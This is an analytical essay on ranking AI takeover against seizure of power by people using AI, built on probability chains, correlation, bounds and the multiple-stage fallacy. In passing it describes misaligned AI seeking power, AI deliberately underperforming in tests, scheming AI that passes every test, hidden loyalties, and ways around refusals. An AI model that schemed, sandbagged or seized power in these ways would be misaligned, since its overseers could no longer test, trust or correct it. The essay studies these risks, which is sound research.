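For the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in total damage than the language model did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans' distribution was so skewed that its mean was above the 75th percentile. If the language model underestimates every scenario in the same proportion, its ranking of the nine scenarios would stay the same. The human estimates cover only one scenario, so they can't show whether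 it does.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and describe the comparisons between scenarios as a proof of concept. Murray and colleagues also list several limits of the method:

- The experts' ranges describe doubt about average values. If rare attacks cause most of the damage, the method probably underestimates the total, so the team recommends modelling extreme cases separately.
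- The model doesn't link the number of attackers to their probability of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers.
- The scenarios favour familiar kinds of attack and don't add up to a figure for all cyber risk.
- There is little real-world data against which to check the results. AI and the threats it affects are both changing quickly, so it is hard to attribute a change in attacks to a particular level of AI ability.

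Poor testing could also lead the models to underestimate the damage in every scenario, either because testers fail to bring out an AI's full abilities or because the AI deliberately performs badly. The order of the scenarios would stay the same only if the underestimates were roughly proportional.

The team has tested the method in depth only on cyber attacks, though they expect it to work for biological weapons and loss of control over AI. Loss of control has no baseline like the long record of cyber attacks from before attackers used AI, so estimates of it would still rest largely on the kind of judgment that Carlsmith and his reviewers had to make.

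## Factors that rival AI catastrophes share, oppose or move together

In Carlsmith's chain, AI systems take power from people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines a rival outcome, in which a small group or a single person seizes a state with the help of AI systems that serve them. Call the probability of the first outcome A and that of the second B. The two chains look much alike, and *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong announcing the study, says that the threats work in similar ways.

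Similar chains don't always cancel, however. A factor can make one outcome more likely and the other less likely, a single cause can affect several factors at once, and one outcome can prevent the other. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless a source is named.

### A shared step

Both outcomes require very capable AI, which someone builds with probability S. If S is independent of the other factors, it multiplies both chains and cancels in their ratio. But the circumstances in which people build the AI may also affect the other factors.

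Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and S is 0.9 if it is fast and 0.3 if it is slow. Fast progress leaves less time for safety work, so the rest of A's chain comes to 0.3 if progress is fast and 0.1 if it is slow. The rest of B's chain comes to 0.2 either way. Both remainders average 0.2, so cancelling S suggests a tie. The full calculation gives

A = ½ × (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.15

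B = ½ × (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.12.

A is larger because, if very capable AI exists, progress was probably fast. Estimating the later factors on the assumption that the AI already exists, as Carlsmith does, accounts for this. The remainders are then 0.25 and 0.2, and S cancels after all.

### A factor that helps one outcome and hinders the other

Let q be the probability that the AI does what the people who control it want. An AI takeover requires that it doesn't, and a coup with AI's help requires that it does. Let a be the probability that a disobedient AI takes over, and b the probability that someone uses an obedient one to seize power. Then

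A = S(1 − q)a and B = Sqb.

S cancels but q does not. A is larger when (1 − q)a > qb, which rearranges to a > q(a + b). The condition is therefore

q < a/(a + b).

The right-hand side is the break-even value of q, which is 0.75 if a is 0.3 and b is 0.1. The table leaves out S, which multiplies every entry except q.

| q | AI takeover | Seizure of power by people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
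| 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Making AI more obedient reverses which catastrophe is more likely. It also lowers the total risk because a is larger than b, but it would raise the total if b were larger. Knowing which catastrophe is more likely therefore isn't enough to decide whether obedience is worth having.

An opposed factor can greatly change the ranking. The ratio A/B equals (a/b) × (1 − q)/q, so it depends on the odds of obedience. Raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 increases B by only 10% but divides A by 10 and A/B by 11.

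When q is uncertain, the outcome with the higher mean probability can also differ from the one that is larger in most runs. If a is still 0.3, b is still 0.1, and q has a 60% chance of being 0.9 and a 40% chance of being 0.1, then B is larger in 60% of runs. But the mean of q is 0.58, below the break-even value, so A is more likely overall, at 0.126 compared with 0.058 for B before multiplying both by S.

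### Does alignment make misuse likelier?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that alignment, getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, works much like q. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities, and they assume it could dominate humanity if it tried.

If such an AI's goals differ from its designers', it has a reason to take power, since power and resources help with almost any goal. If it pursues the goals of whoever controls it, those people gain the power instead and could use it to subjugate everyone else. They would struggle to carry out a long plan if the AI didn't reliably follow it. Alignment therefore lowers the risk that an AI takes power and raises the risk that the people controlling it subjugate everyone else.

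Their evidence comes from current training methods. Developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers, or alter its internal activations directly, which is called representation engineering. Both give fine control over the model's behaviour, whatever the purpose. Training that makes a model more helpful and honest also makes it more useful to someone who wants dangerous information. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove them. The inventors of constitutional AI, in which a language model supplies the ratings, acknowledged that it could make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

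The danger from each method depends on who has access to the model. Anyone who can use a model can try to get past its refusals with prompts. Retraining it requires at least access to a fine-tuning service, and altering its activations requires access to its internals. Its designers can do all three, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard misuse by designers, or by a government that coerces them, as the most straightforward route.

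This evidence supports the direction of the link but gives little indication of its size. None of these studies measured how much the probability of either catastrophe would change with better alignment, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative".

Some objections concern a, the danger from misaligned AI. One is that extreme power may be little more useful than moderate power, and that trying to get it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that extreme power does help with open-ended goals, such as maximizing pleasure, and that a vastly superior AI might find it easy to obtain. Another objection is that AI may follow habits suited to particular situations instead of pursuing a few fixed goals. They answer that capable AI will need to plan, and that habits can include seeking power. If the objections have some force, a is smaller and the break-even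 value of q falls, but the formula stays the same.

Two other objections are to the formula itself. One is that developers could align AI with everyone's interests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this would avoid the conflict in principle, but reply that in practice someone could use the same techniques to retrain the AI to serve a narrower group.

The other is that an aligned AI might refuse to help with a coup. They grant that a superhuman AI firmly committed to resisting misuse would mostly succeed. But training might instil that goal imperfectly, and customers want obedient assistants. Some safety researchers also want AI to accept correction, which would let people redirect it to harmful ends.

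To allow for refusal, let q be the probability that the AI is aligned in the sense that it won't seize power for itself, and let r be the probability that an aligned AI also refuses to help anyone else do so. B becomes Sq(1 − r)b, and the break-even value becomes

q = a/(a + (1 − r)b).

When a is 0.3, b is 0.1 and r is 0.5, this is 0.86 instead of 0.75. Raising r lowers the risk of a coup without raising the risk of an AI takeover. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules for this purpose, such as requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to build hidden loyalties into other systems. They admit that such rules are hard to write, because leaders have some legitimate authority and an AI may not know whether an order is legal.

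Partial alignment can also leave both risks high. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that an AI might obey well enough to carry out one catastrophic act of misuse, but not reliably enough to rule out a takeover. A small improvement in alignment could then raise B a lot while hardly lowering A.

### Several steps with one cause

The speed of AI progress could affect several steps in Carlsmith's chain, though it isn't a step itself. Fast progress would leave less time to solve alignment, to test systems before deploying them, and to respond when something went wrong. Someone who underestimates the speed may therefore underestimate the probabilities of all the affected steps together.

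Nuclear risk analysts call this kind of link state-of-knowledge correlation. The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009), a manual on probabilistic risk assessment from the US nuclear regulator, explains it with an example from a 1981 paper by George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan. A system has two identical valves and fails only if both fail to open. One valve's failure doesn't cause the other's. But nobody knows the exact failure probability, X, of that type of valve, and it is the same for both. The chance that both fail is therefore X², and

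mean of X² = (mean of X)² + variance of X.

Squaring the mean of X, 0.0015, gives a failure probability of 2.3 in a million for the system, but the correct mean is 6 in a million, 2.7 times as high. Treating the valves' probabilities as independent also understates the variance of the result by a factor of about 50.

The error can spread through an analysis. Plant models contain an enormous number of failure combinations, so analysts discard those below a cutoff. If they ignore the correlation, they may discard combinations that belong in the total.

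Wilson and Hunt (2000) argue that the correction gives overly cautious answers and that assuming uncorrelated data is more realistic. As with the aluminium in life-cycle assessments, drawing a separate rate for each valve is appropriate for real differences between valves, but not for uncertainty about a rate they all share.

In a chain for an AI catastrophe, the effect can be large enough to change a ranking. Suppose A requires three steps, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with equal chances. Each step's mean is 50%. If the three probabilities are independent, A is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If a single cause sets all three, they are all 10% or all 90%, and

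A = ½ × (0.1³ + 0.9³) = ½ × (0.001 + 0.729) = 36.5%.

A rival outcome with a probability of 25% is twice as likely as A in the first case and about two thirds as likely as A in the second. If we are unsure which case applies, A is more likely than its rival when the chance of a single cause exceeds 52%.

Correct conditional estimates already include this effect. The first step has a probability of 50%. If it happens, the chance that the cause is at its high setting rises to 90%, so the second step has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If that happens too, the third has a probability of 89%. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.82 and 0.89 gives 36.5% again. The error comes from using 50% for every step instead of updating the estimate on the earlier steps. Correlated answers probably had a similar effect in the 2022 survey of AI risk.

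The same care applies to the last step, how bad the outcome would be. Estimates for this step should describe the AIs and people that would actually take over. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) compares the values of an AI that seizes power with those of a person who does. An AI takeover would suggest that alignment had failed, so a typical AI's values are a poor guide to those of an AI that takes over. A person willing to seize power is also likely to be more ruthless than most.

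### Causes that affect both chains

Some causes would make both catastrophes more likely, most obviously competition between companies or countries. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) argue that competition amplifies every kind of AI risk, as do accidents, corporate indifference, poor coordination and unpredictability. Davidson and colleagues fear that military rivalry will lead governments to deploy autonomous weapons without adequate safeguards, which would help anyone planning a coup. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that AI races also encourage reckless development in general.

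Fast progress could work in a similar way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that if growth accelerates enough, a small lead widens over time even when everyone follows the same path, which concentrates power. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), such concentration in a few AI companies could put either the AI systems or the people who control them in a position to seize power.

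A cause like this cancels as a shared factor only if it multiplies both chains by the same amount. Suppose one cause sets all three steps of A, as before, and B depends on that cause through only one step, which is also 10% or 90%, followed by a step fixed at 50%.

| Setting of the common cause | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 5% |
| High | 72.9% | 45% |
| Equal chances of each | 36.5% | 25% |

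The cause raises both probabilities and also determines which is larger. If better coordination between governments reduced the chance of the high setting from 50% to 10%, A would fall to 7.4% and B to 9%. Both would be much less likely, but B would now be more likely than A. The two are equally likely when the chance of the high setting is about 15%.

This example includes correlation both within a chain and between chains. Correlation within a chain changes its mean, as it did for A. Correlation between chains changes the share of runs in which each is larger but not their means, so it can't affect which event is more probable. In the earlier lognormal example, A exceeded B in 89% of runs when the chains' own factors were independent. That share rises to 96% if the logarithms of those factors have a correlation of 0.5, because the chains' errors partly cancel, and falls to 84% if the correlation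 is −0.5.

Policies can push the chains in the same direction or in opposite ones. A reply in the comments on *AI-enabled coups* lists several measures that should reduce the risks of both human and AI takeover, including checks for hidden goals and security against tampering with AI systems. But it suggests that merging AI development into one central project would probably make a human takeover more likely and an AI takeover less likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are unsure about publishing a model's weights, the numbers that define it, because publication gives more people a chance to misuse the model but also helps independent safety research and limits the concentration of power.

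### When one outcome prevents the other

One catastrophe can also prevent another by happening first. A person who has seized power might stop anyone else from building dangerous AI, and an AI that has taken over would leave people no chance to stage a coup.

A hazard is the yearly rate at which an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. With a constant hazard h, the chance that it happens within t years is 1 − e^(−ht). Suppose people using AI have a 2% hazard of seizing power throughout the next 20 years. AI itself can't take over for the first ten years, but has a hazard of 4.5% for the remaining ten. Taken alone, the chance that people seize power (B) is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%, and the chance that AI takes over (A) is 1 − e^(−0.45), or 36%.

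Now suppose that whichever happens first prevents the other:

- In the first ten years, only people can seize power. The chance that they do is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%, which leaves an 82% chance that nothing has happened.
- In the last ten years, the combined hazard is 6.5%. If nothing has happened before, the chance that one of the two happens is 1 − e^(−0.65), or 48%.
- AI accounts for 4.5/6.5, or 69%, of those cases. A is therefore 0.82 × 0.48 × 0.69, or 27%.
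- People account for the other 31%, which adds 12 percentage points to their 18%. B is therefore 30%.

The order reversed because people had a ten-year start. If both hazards had begun in the same year and stayed constant, prevention would have lowered both probabilities without changing their order. Here the two methods disagree whenever the AI's hazard is between 4% and about 5.1% a year. An analyst who estimates each chain as if the other outcome didn't exist will miss the difference.

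In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson expects people to have such a head start, because AI with a secret loyalty to someone will probably become feasible before AI that schemes for itself. A scheming AI would have to work out alone how to pass every test and when to act, while a company could put a million AI systems to work on training another to do both. But he also thinks the company might be unsure for most of that head start whether others would detect the loyalty, which could delay an attempt.

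His interviewer, Daniel Filan, adds that plotters might hesitate because an AI that can hide its loyalty to them from everyone else might also be hiding its own aims from them. Davidson replies that a company already willing to deploy the AI has accepted this risk. But he concedes that plotters would need to spread their AI faster and more widely than they otherwise would, so fear of misalignment might still hold them back. Plotters' beliefs about q are therefore a second link between alignment and coups.

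Commenters on the LessWrong post disagree about how much a coup would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. One argues that it would end the competition that causes most of the danger. Finnveden, who co-wrote the study, agrees that the remaining risk would be much lower, since an AI that could have kept power but handed it to the coup's leader has given some evidence of being aligned. Another commenter replies that the race between countries would continue, and that a misaligned AI might keep using its human allies until it no longer needed them. Finnveden accepts that a close international race would weaken the argument.

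Partial prevention is enough to change the ranking again. Suppose a seizure of power by people only halves the later hazard of an AI takeover, while an AI takeover still rules out a later seizure by people. The probability of an AI takeover within the 20 years is then 32%, against 30% for a seizure by people.

The same critic of Finnveden's argument adds that a coup would show that the world had "dropped the ball" on precautions, some of which also guard against AI takeover. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless, and a coup and an AI takeover each have a 5% chance in a careful world and a 45% chance in a careless one. Before any coup, the probability of an AI takeover is 25%. After a coup, there is a 90% chance that the world is careless, so the probability of an AI takeover rises to 41% if the coup itself does nothing to prevent one. A coup would have to prevent 39%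 of later AI takeovers just to bring the risk back to 25%.

Some sequences belong to both chains. Davidson and colleagues warn that people might attempt a coup with AI that only appears to be aligned, succeed at first, and then lose power to the AI. In the earlier example, a is 0.3, b is 0.1 and the break-even value of q is 0.75. If a third of the AI takeovers begin with such a coup, and an analyst counts those cases as seizures of power by people, A becomes 0.2S(1 − q) and B becomes 0.1S. The break-even value of q drops to 0.5. For any q between 0.5 and 0.75, the ranking depends on whether the analyst classifies these cases by who seizes power first or by who ends up with it.

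## A worked ranking: takeover by AI and seizure of power by people using AI

To rank a takeover by AI against a seizure of power by people using AI, an analyst first has to decide which events belong to each category. Otherwise both chains may count the same event, or one chain may cover a single country while the other covers the whole world.

### Defining the two outcomes

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales defines an AI takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in the process. This definition excludes both people using AI to seize power for themselves and a world that AI has made too complex for people to understand or shape.

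Bales also distinguishes three things an AI takeover might do to people. AI systems might hold illegitimate power over them, take away their ability to build good lives, or end human influence over the course of civilization. The last separates the two outcomes most clearly, because a dictator's influence is still human influence. A seizure of power by one person therefore doesn't count as a takeover by AI, however badly everyone else fares.

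Davidson and colleagues examine the rival outcome, in which people seize power using AI that surpasses top human experts in skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian governments could lose control of the AI they rely on, uses the political scientists Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup because it has a clear end point. Under that definition, AI systems can contribute to a coup, but coordination among them doesn't make an event a coup.

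These accounts differ in scale. Davidson and colleagues focus on a single country, while Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare an "AGI takeover catastrophe" with an "AGI misuse catastrophe" that both affect all of humanity. Comparing a worldwide takeover with a national coup would favour the coup, since one country is easier to seize than the world. The definitions below therefore use the same scale for both outcomes:

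- **Takeover by AI:** AI systems take control of the government of a country that leads in AI, against the wishes of the people who are supposed to control those systems.
- **Seizure of power by people:** One person or a small group illegally takes or keeps control of such a government, using AI for work that would otherwise need many human supporters.

An event counts only if it begins by the end of 2040 and the new rulers hold power for a year. If several attempts succeed, only the first to last a year counts. If a coup leader loses power to the AI after six months, the outcome is a takeover by AI. If the coup leader loses it after two years, the outcome is a seizure of power by people. The one-year limit is arbitrary, but any fixed limit prevents an analyst from counting the same event twice.

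Several other ways of losing power fit neither definition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes AI slowly replacing human labour and thought, which weakens voting and consumer choice without any abrupt takeover. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes an unintentional seizure, in which governments come to depend on a company's AI and the company gains power without planning to. Elected leaders can also expand their powers by legal steps. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* reports that this is now a more common form of democratic erosion than the classic coup. Any of these could be more likely than either outcome in the ranking.

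### Ranges and results

The chains use the earlier opposed-factor formula, with A = S(1 − q)a for takeover by AI and B = Sqb for seizure of power by people. The ranges in the table are illustrative, not taken from a survey, forecast or measurement, and another analyst could defend very different ones.

| Factor | Meaning | Range | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | someone builds AI that surpasses top experts in the skills needed to seize power | 0.4 to 0.95 | uniform | 0.675 |
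| q | that AI obeys the people who control it | 0.2 to 0.9 | uniform | 0.55 |
| a | AI takes over, if it doesn't obey | 0.02 to 0.5 | log-uniform | 0.149 |
| b | people use AI to seize power, if it obeys | 0.005 to 0.2 | log-uniform | 0.053 |

A single q is a simplification, because some AI systems might obey while others don't. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the tradeoff between the two risks depends on context and needs empirical study, and can't be proved from the concepts alone.

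The mean of a uniform distribution is its midpoint. The mean of a log-uniform distribution is the difference between its limits divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio. For a, this is 0.48/ln 25 = 0.149, and for b it is 0.195/ln 40 = 0.053. If the four factors are independent, the means multiply:

A = 0.675 × 0.45 × 0.149 = 4.5%

B = 0.675 × 0.55 × 0.053 = 2.0%.

Takeover by AI is therefore about 2.3 times as likely as seizure of power by people using AI. Because the definitions don't overlap, the two probabilities add up to a 6.5% chance that one or the other happens.

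The share of runs in which takeover is larger than seizure depends only on a, b and q. For a fixed q, it is the chance that a/b exceeds q/(1 − q), which is 96% when q is 0.2, 78% when q is 0.5 and 24% when q is 0.9. Averaged over the whole range of q, it is about 70%. Takeover is at least twice as large as seizure in 55% of runs, seizure is at least twice as large as takeover in 18%, and the two are within a factor of two in the other 27%.

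The outcome with the higher mean also ranks higher in most runs. If it didn't, the ranking would still follow the means, because each outcome is a single event.

### What the order depends on

The log ratio shows how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty about which product is larger:

log(A/B) = log a − log b + log((1 − q)/q).

The range of a spans 1.40 orders of magnitude, so its log variance is 1.40²/12, or 0.163. The range of b spans 1.60, which gives 0.214. The log of the odds (1 − q)/q isn't uniform, so its variance has to be computed numerically, and is 0.164. The total is 0.541, with about 30% from a, 40% from b, 30% from q and none from S.

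Both chains must use the same draw of q, as they do for S, but for the opposite reason. Separate draws of q would hide real uncertainty, because a high q lowers one product and raises the other. They would reduce q's contribution to the variance from 0.164 to 0.087 and make the ranking look more secure than it is.

A factor can change the ratio greatly without changing the order, so these shares alone don't justify studying b first. *Sensitivity in risk analyses with uncertain numbers* (Ferson and Tucker, 2006) defines sensitivity analysis as the study of how changes in a model's inputs influence its results, and here the result of interest is the order. Break-even values show which factors can change the order.

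With the other means unchanged, the two outcomes are equally likely when q averages

0.149/(0.149 + 0.053) = 0.74.

The table gives the break-even mean for each factor and the chance that learning the factor's exact value would put seizure by people ahead. The last column applies to someone who must name one of the two outcomes and wins a prize if it happens. Naming takeover gives a 4.5% chance of winning, and learning a factor first would raise that chance.

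| Factor | Share of variance | Break-even mean | Chance that its exact value would reverse the order | Gain in the chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 30% | 0.065 | 36% | 0.29 |
| q | 30% | 0.74 | 23% | 0.25 |
| b | 40% | 0.122 | 13% | 0.18 |
| S | 0% | none | 0% | 0 |

Although b has the largest share of the variance, it is the least useful of the three factors to learn, because most of its range lies far below its break-even value. Learning that b is 0.005 instead of 0.03 would make the ratio six times larger, but takeover already leads at 0.03. More than a third of the distribution of a lies below its break-even value, so a deserves study first. But if a is much harder to investigate than q, a study of q could be the better use of money.

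The three break-even values all correspond to the same margin, a factor of 2.3. Takeover loses its lead if a falls by that factor, or if b or the odds of obedience rise by it. Smaller errors can also eliminate the lead if they combine. If the mean of a is a third lower and the mean of b is 50% higher, the probabilities before multiplying by S are nearly equal, at 0.045 and 0.044.

The margin also depends on the upper limits of the log-uniform ranges, which are often the hardest numbers to defend. Lowering the upper limit of a from 0.5 to about 0.15, or raising the upper limit of b from 0.2 to about 0.59, would make the outcomes equally likely. Someone who agrees with every other range but thinks a disobedient AI has at most a 15% chance of taking over should not accept the ranking.

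### Factors that rise and fall together

All these results assume the factors are independent, which they may not be. Suppose developers who invest heavily in AI also make it more obedient. Then q might be high when AI is most capable of seizing power, whether for itself or for its controllers, so a and b would be high too.

To test an extreme version, let u be a random number between 0 and 1 that sets every linked factor at the same percentile of its range. For example, u = 0.5 gives the medians, with q at 0.55, a at 0.1 and b at 0.032. If q, a and b rise together this way, the mean of (1 − q)a is 0.043 and the mean of qb is 0.038. Takeover is still more likely, but only by 12%. The dependence makes takeover less likely because a is high when disobedience is unlikely, and makes seizure more likely because b is high when obedience is likely.

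If S is independent of the other three factors, multiplying by its mean gives 2.9% for takeover and 2.6% for seizure. But heavy investment would probably also make it more likely that someone builds capable AI. If S rises with the other factors, the order narrowly reverses, to 3.1% for takeover and 3.2% for seizure.

S still cancels from the ratio in every run, so takeover is larger in 77% of runs whether S is linked to the other factors or not. But S no longer cancels from the means. The mean of a product is

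mean of S × X = (mean of S) × (mean of X) + covariance of S and X,

where X is the rest of the chain. When S rises with the other factors, the covariance adds 0.24 percentage points to takeover and 0.64 to seizure. Three values of u show why the second figure is larger.

| u | S | q | a | b | Takeover by AI | Seizure by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.64% | 0.04% |
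| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.8% | 17.1% |

Seizure is far more likely than takeover near the top of the range, where capable AI is also most likely to exist. S gives those cases more weight and the cases near the bottom less.

If the later factors are conditional on someone having built the AI, S cancels, as it did in the example of fast and slow progress. The remaining factors multiply to 4.7% for takeover and 4.8% for seizure, and multiplying both by S, which is 0.675, doesn't change their order.

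This reversal happens only if the factors are almost perfectly dependent. Suppose there is a chance w that all four factors rise together perfectly and a chance 1 − w that they are independent. Seizure ranks above takeover only if w is above 97%.

Other common causes would widen takeover's lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China could drive down safety standards. A state that won might dominate the others, but if its superintelligence escaped control, the AI might dominate instead. In the example, a race could raise S, a and b while lowering q. If the link is perfect, takeover rises to 7.6% and seizure falls to 1.5%.

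| How the factors vary | Takeover by AI | Seizure by people |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| q, a and b rise together, S independent | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| S, q, a and b all rise together | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| S, a and b rise together while q falls | 7.6% | 1.5% |

Whether the common cause raises or lowers q therefore matters more than whether there is a common cause. If more investment in AI improves obedience, takeover and seizure could become almost equally likely, but if it leads to haste that makes obedience worse, takeover could become five times as likely as seizure.

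### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

An analyst may not know how the factors depend on each other. Trying a few patterns of dependence can reveal one that reverses the ranking, but it can't prove that the ranking always holds. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, instead calculate the lowest and highest results that any dependence could produce.

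The simplest case concerns two events with known probabilities x and y. The chance that both happen lies between limits named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, x + y − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(x, y).

The chance that both events happen can't exceed the chance of the less likely one. If x and y add up to more than 1, the chance of both is at least the excess. Ferson and colleagues give an example with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22. If the events are independent, the chance of both is about 0.064. Without that assumption, it could be anything from 0 to 0.22. Knowing that neither event makes the other less likely narrows the range to between 0.064 and 0.22.

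These limits seldom help to rank unlikely outcomes. If the probabilities of two steps in a chain add up to less than 1, the chain's lower limit is zero, which can't exceed its rival's upper limit. Conditional estimates avoid the problem because each one takes the earlier steps into account.

Bounds are more useful for uncertainty about the factors' values. For two positive quantities with known distributions, the mean of their product is highest when they rise together and lowest when one rises as the other falls. Ferson and colleagues describe a simple way to sample both extremes. Each run draws a random percentile u, then takes both quantities at u for the highest mean, or one at u and the other at 1 − u for the lowest.

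In the example, this puts the mean of (1 − q)a between 0.043 and 0.091, and the mean of qb between 0.020 and 0.038. If S is independent of q, a and b, the probability of takeover is between 2.9% and 6.2%, and the probability of seizure is between 1.3% and 2.6%. These ranges don't overlap, so takeover is more likely however q, a and b depend on one another. If S may also depend on them, takeover is not guaranteed to be more likely, as the reversal found earlier shows.

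The share of runs is much less secure than the means. Suppose q is fixed at 0.55, so that takeover is larger whenever a is more than 1.22 times b. Different relationships between a and b give very different shares:

- If a and b are independent, takeover is larger in 74% of runs.
- If they rise together, it is larger in every run, because a is always between 2.5 and 4 times b.
- If one rises as the other falls, it is larger in 64% of runs.
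- The lowest share that any dependence can produce is 32%.

Pairing the lowest 68% of the values of a, in order, with the highest 68% of the values of b gives 32%. In each of those pairs, a is no more than 1.22 times b. The remaining high values of a go with the remaining low values of b, and takeover is larger in all of these remaining pairs.

An analyst who varied the correlation from its lowest value to its highest would see takeover lead in 64% to 100% of runs, and might conclude that it leads in most runs under any dependence. Ferson and colleagues warn against this test because it misses more complicated patterns of dependence. They also show that knowing that two quantities have zero correlation can be hardly better than knowing nothing about their dependence.

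The pairing that produces 32% is contrived and would be a poor forecast. It leaves both means unchanged because a and b belong to different chains.

Ferson and colleagues recommend starting with no assumption about dependence, rather than assuming independence, and adding one only when there is evidence for it. An analyst can do this for some pairs of factors and still treat others as independent. Ferson and colleagues concede that the resulting bounds can be wide and that partial knowledge often narrows them only a little. They see bounds too wide to support a decision as a reason to collect more data. In the AI example, this approach is most useful for S, because the order is guaranteed by assuming that S is independent of the other factors.

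If an analyst states limits but not distributions, the bounds are wider still, and the ratio A/B could be anything from 1/90 to 400. Calculating each product's limits separately and then dividing them would give an even wider range, from about 1/210 to 950, because it lets S be low in one chain and high in the other. Ferson and colleagues recommend rearranging a formula so that each uncertain quantity appears only once. Here the rearranged ratio is (1/q − 1) × a/b, which does not contain S.

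### A checklist for ranking two outcomes

1. **Define the outcomes.** Give both the same deadline, geographical scale and end point. State which outcome a mixed case belongs to, and list similar events that count as neither.
2. **Estimate each factor given the earlier steps.** Cancel a shared factor only if the later estimates already assume that the shared step has happened.
3. **Report more than the order.** Give both means, the share of runs in which each outcome is larger, and how often the difference is big enough to matter. Say which of these decides the ranking and why.
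4. **Give the break-even values.** Readers who disagree with a range can then see whether their own estimate would change the order. Include the overall margin, because several small errors can exceed it together.
5. **Test the dependence.** Run the calculation with linked factors rising together and with some rising as others fall. Use bounds where nobody knows how two factors are related.
6. **Study the factor most likely to change the order.** This may not be the one with the widest range. Compare what each study would cost and how much it could narrow the estimate.
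7. **Report no order if a plausible change reverses it.** The change might be to a factor, to the dependence or to the rule for mixed cases. If the reversal happens only under a specific condition, report the order together with that condition.

In this example, an analyst who accepts the ranges can report that takeover by AI is more likely if they think the factors are roughly independent, or that a race would make AI less obedient. An analyst who expects heavy investment to raise all four factors nearly together should not rank the two outcomes, because the gap between 3.1% and 3.2% is far smaller than the uncertainty about any of the ranges.

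## How the choice and number of steps can change the order

In the worked ranking, the probability that a disobedient AI takes over, a, has a mean of 14.9%. An analyst could split this factor into four steps: the AI tries to take power, avoids detection, overcomes resistance, and keeps control for a year. Someone with little to go on might put each step at 50%. Their product is 6.25%, just below the break-even value of 6.5%, so seizure of power by people moves ahead of takeover by AI. Each step would have to be about 62% to keep the original 14.9%. The order therefore depends on whether the steps are put at 50% or 62%, a difference few people could justify.

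### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016 the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

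Yudkowsky's main criticism is that people fail to update on the earlier steps. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought. In the earlier example, a single cause set the probability of every step at either 10% or 90%. If the same were true of Silver's six stages, a candidate who had passed four would have an 81% chance of passing the other two, not 25%. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should update do so too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing it.

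He also thinks people avoid high probabilities. The market's 74% implied something like a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention. Without a market to back them up, anyone giving such numbers would have sounded overconfident. Someone who never gives any step more than 80% can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps, and a sceptic has a motive to add them.

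The remaining error is treating a step as necessary when it can be bypassed. Yudkowsky doubts that this error mattered much in Silver's forecast, though Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight in the sixth never happened.

One forecast can't show that the method is unsound, since an outcome with a true probability of 2% still happens one time in fifty. Jeff Kaufman makes a similar complaint in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, so that people frozen after death are one day revived, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman replies that he did condition each step on the earlier ones. For example, he thought simulating a frozen person's brain was unlikely to cost too much, because a society able to do it at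 all would probably have very cheap computers.

Kaufman concedes that full updating is hard, and that the first version of his estimate had so many categories for "other" failures that they added up to 75%. But businesses routinely multiply steps to predict what share of potential customers will buy, and he finds that this works much better than guessing the final share directly. However, businesses can measure each step and soon learn whether the prediction was right, while nobody has comparable feedback about AI catastrophes.

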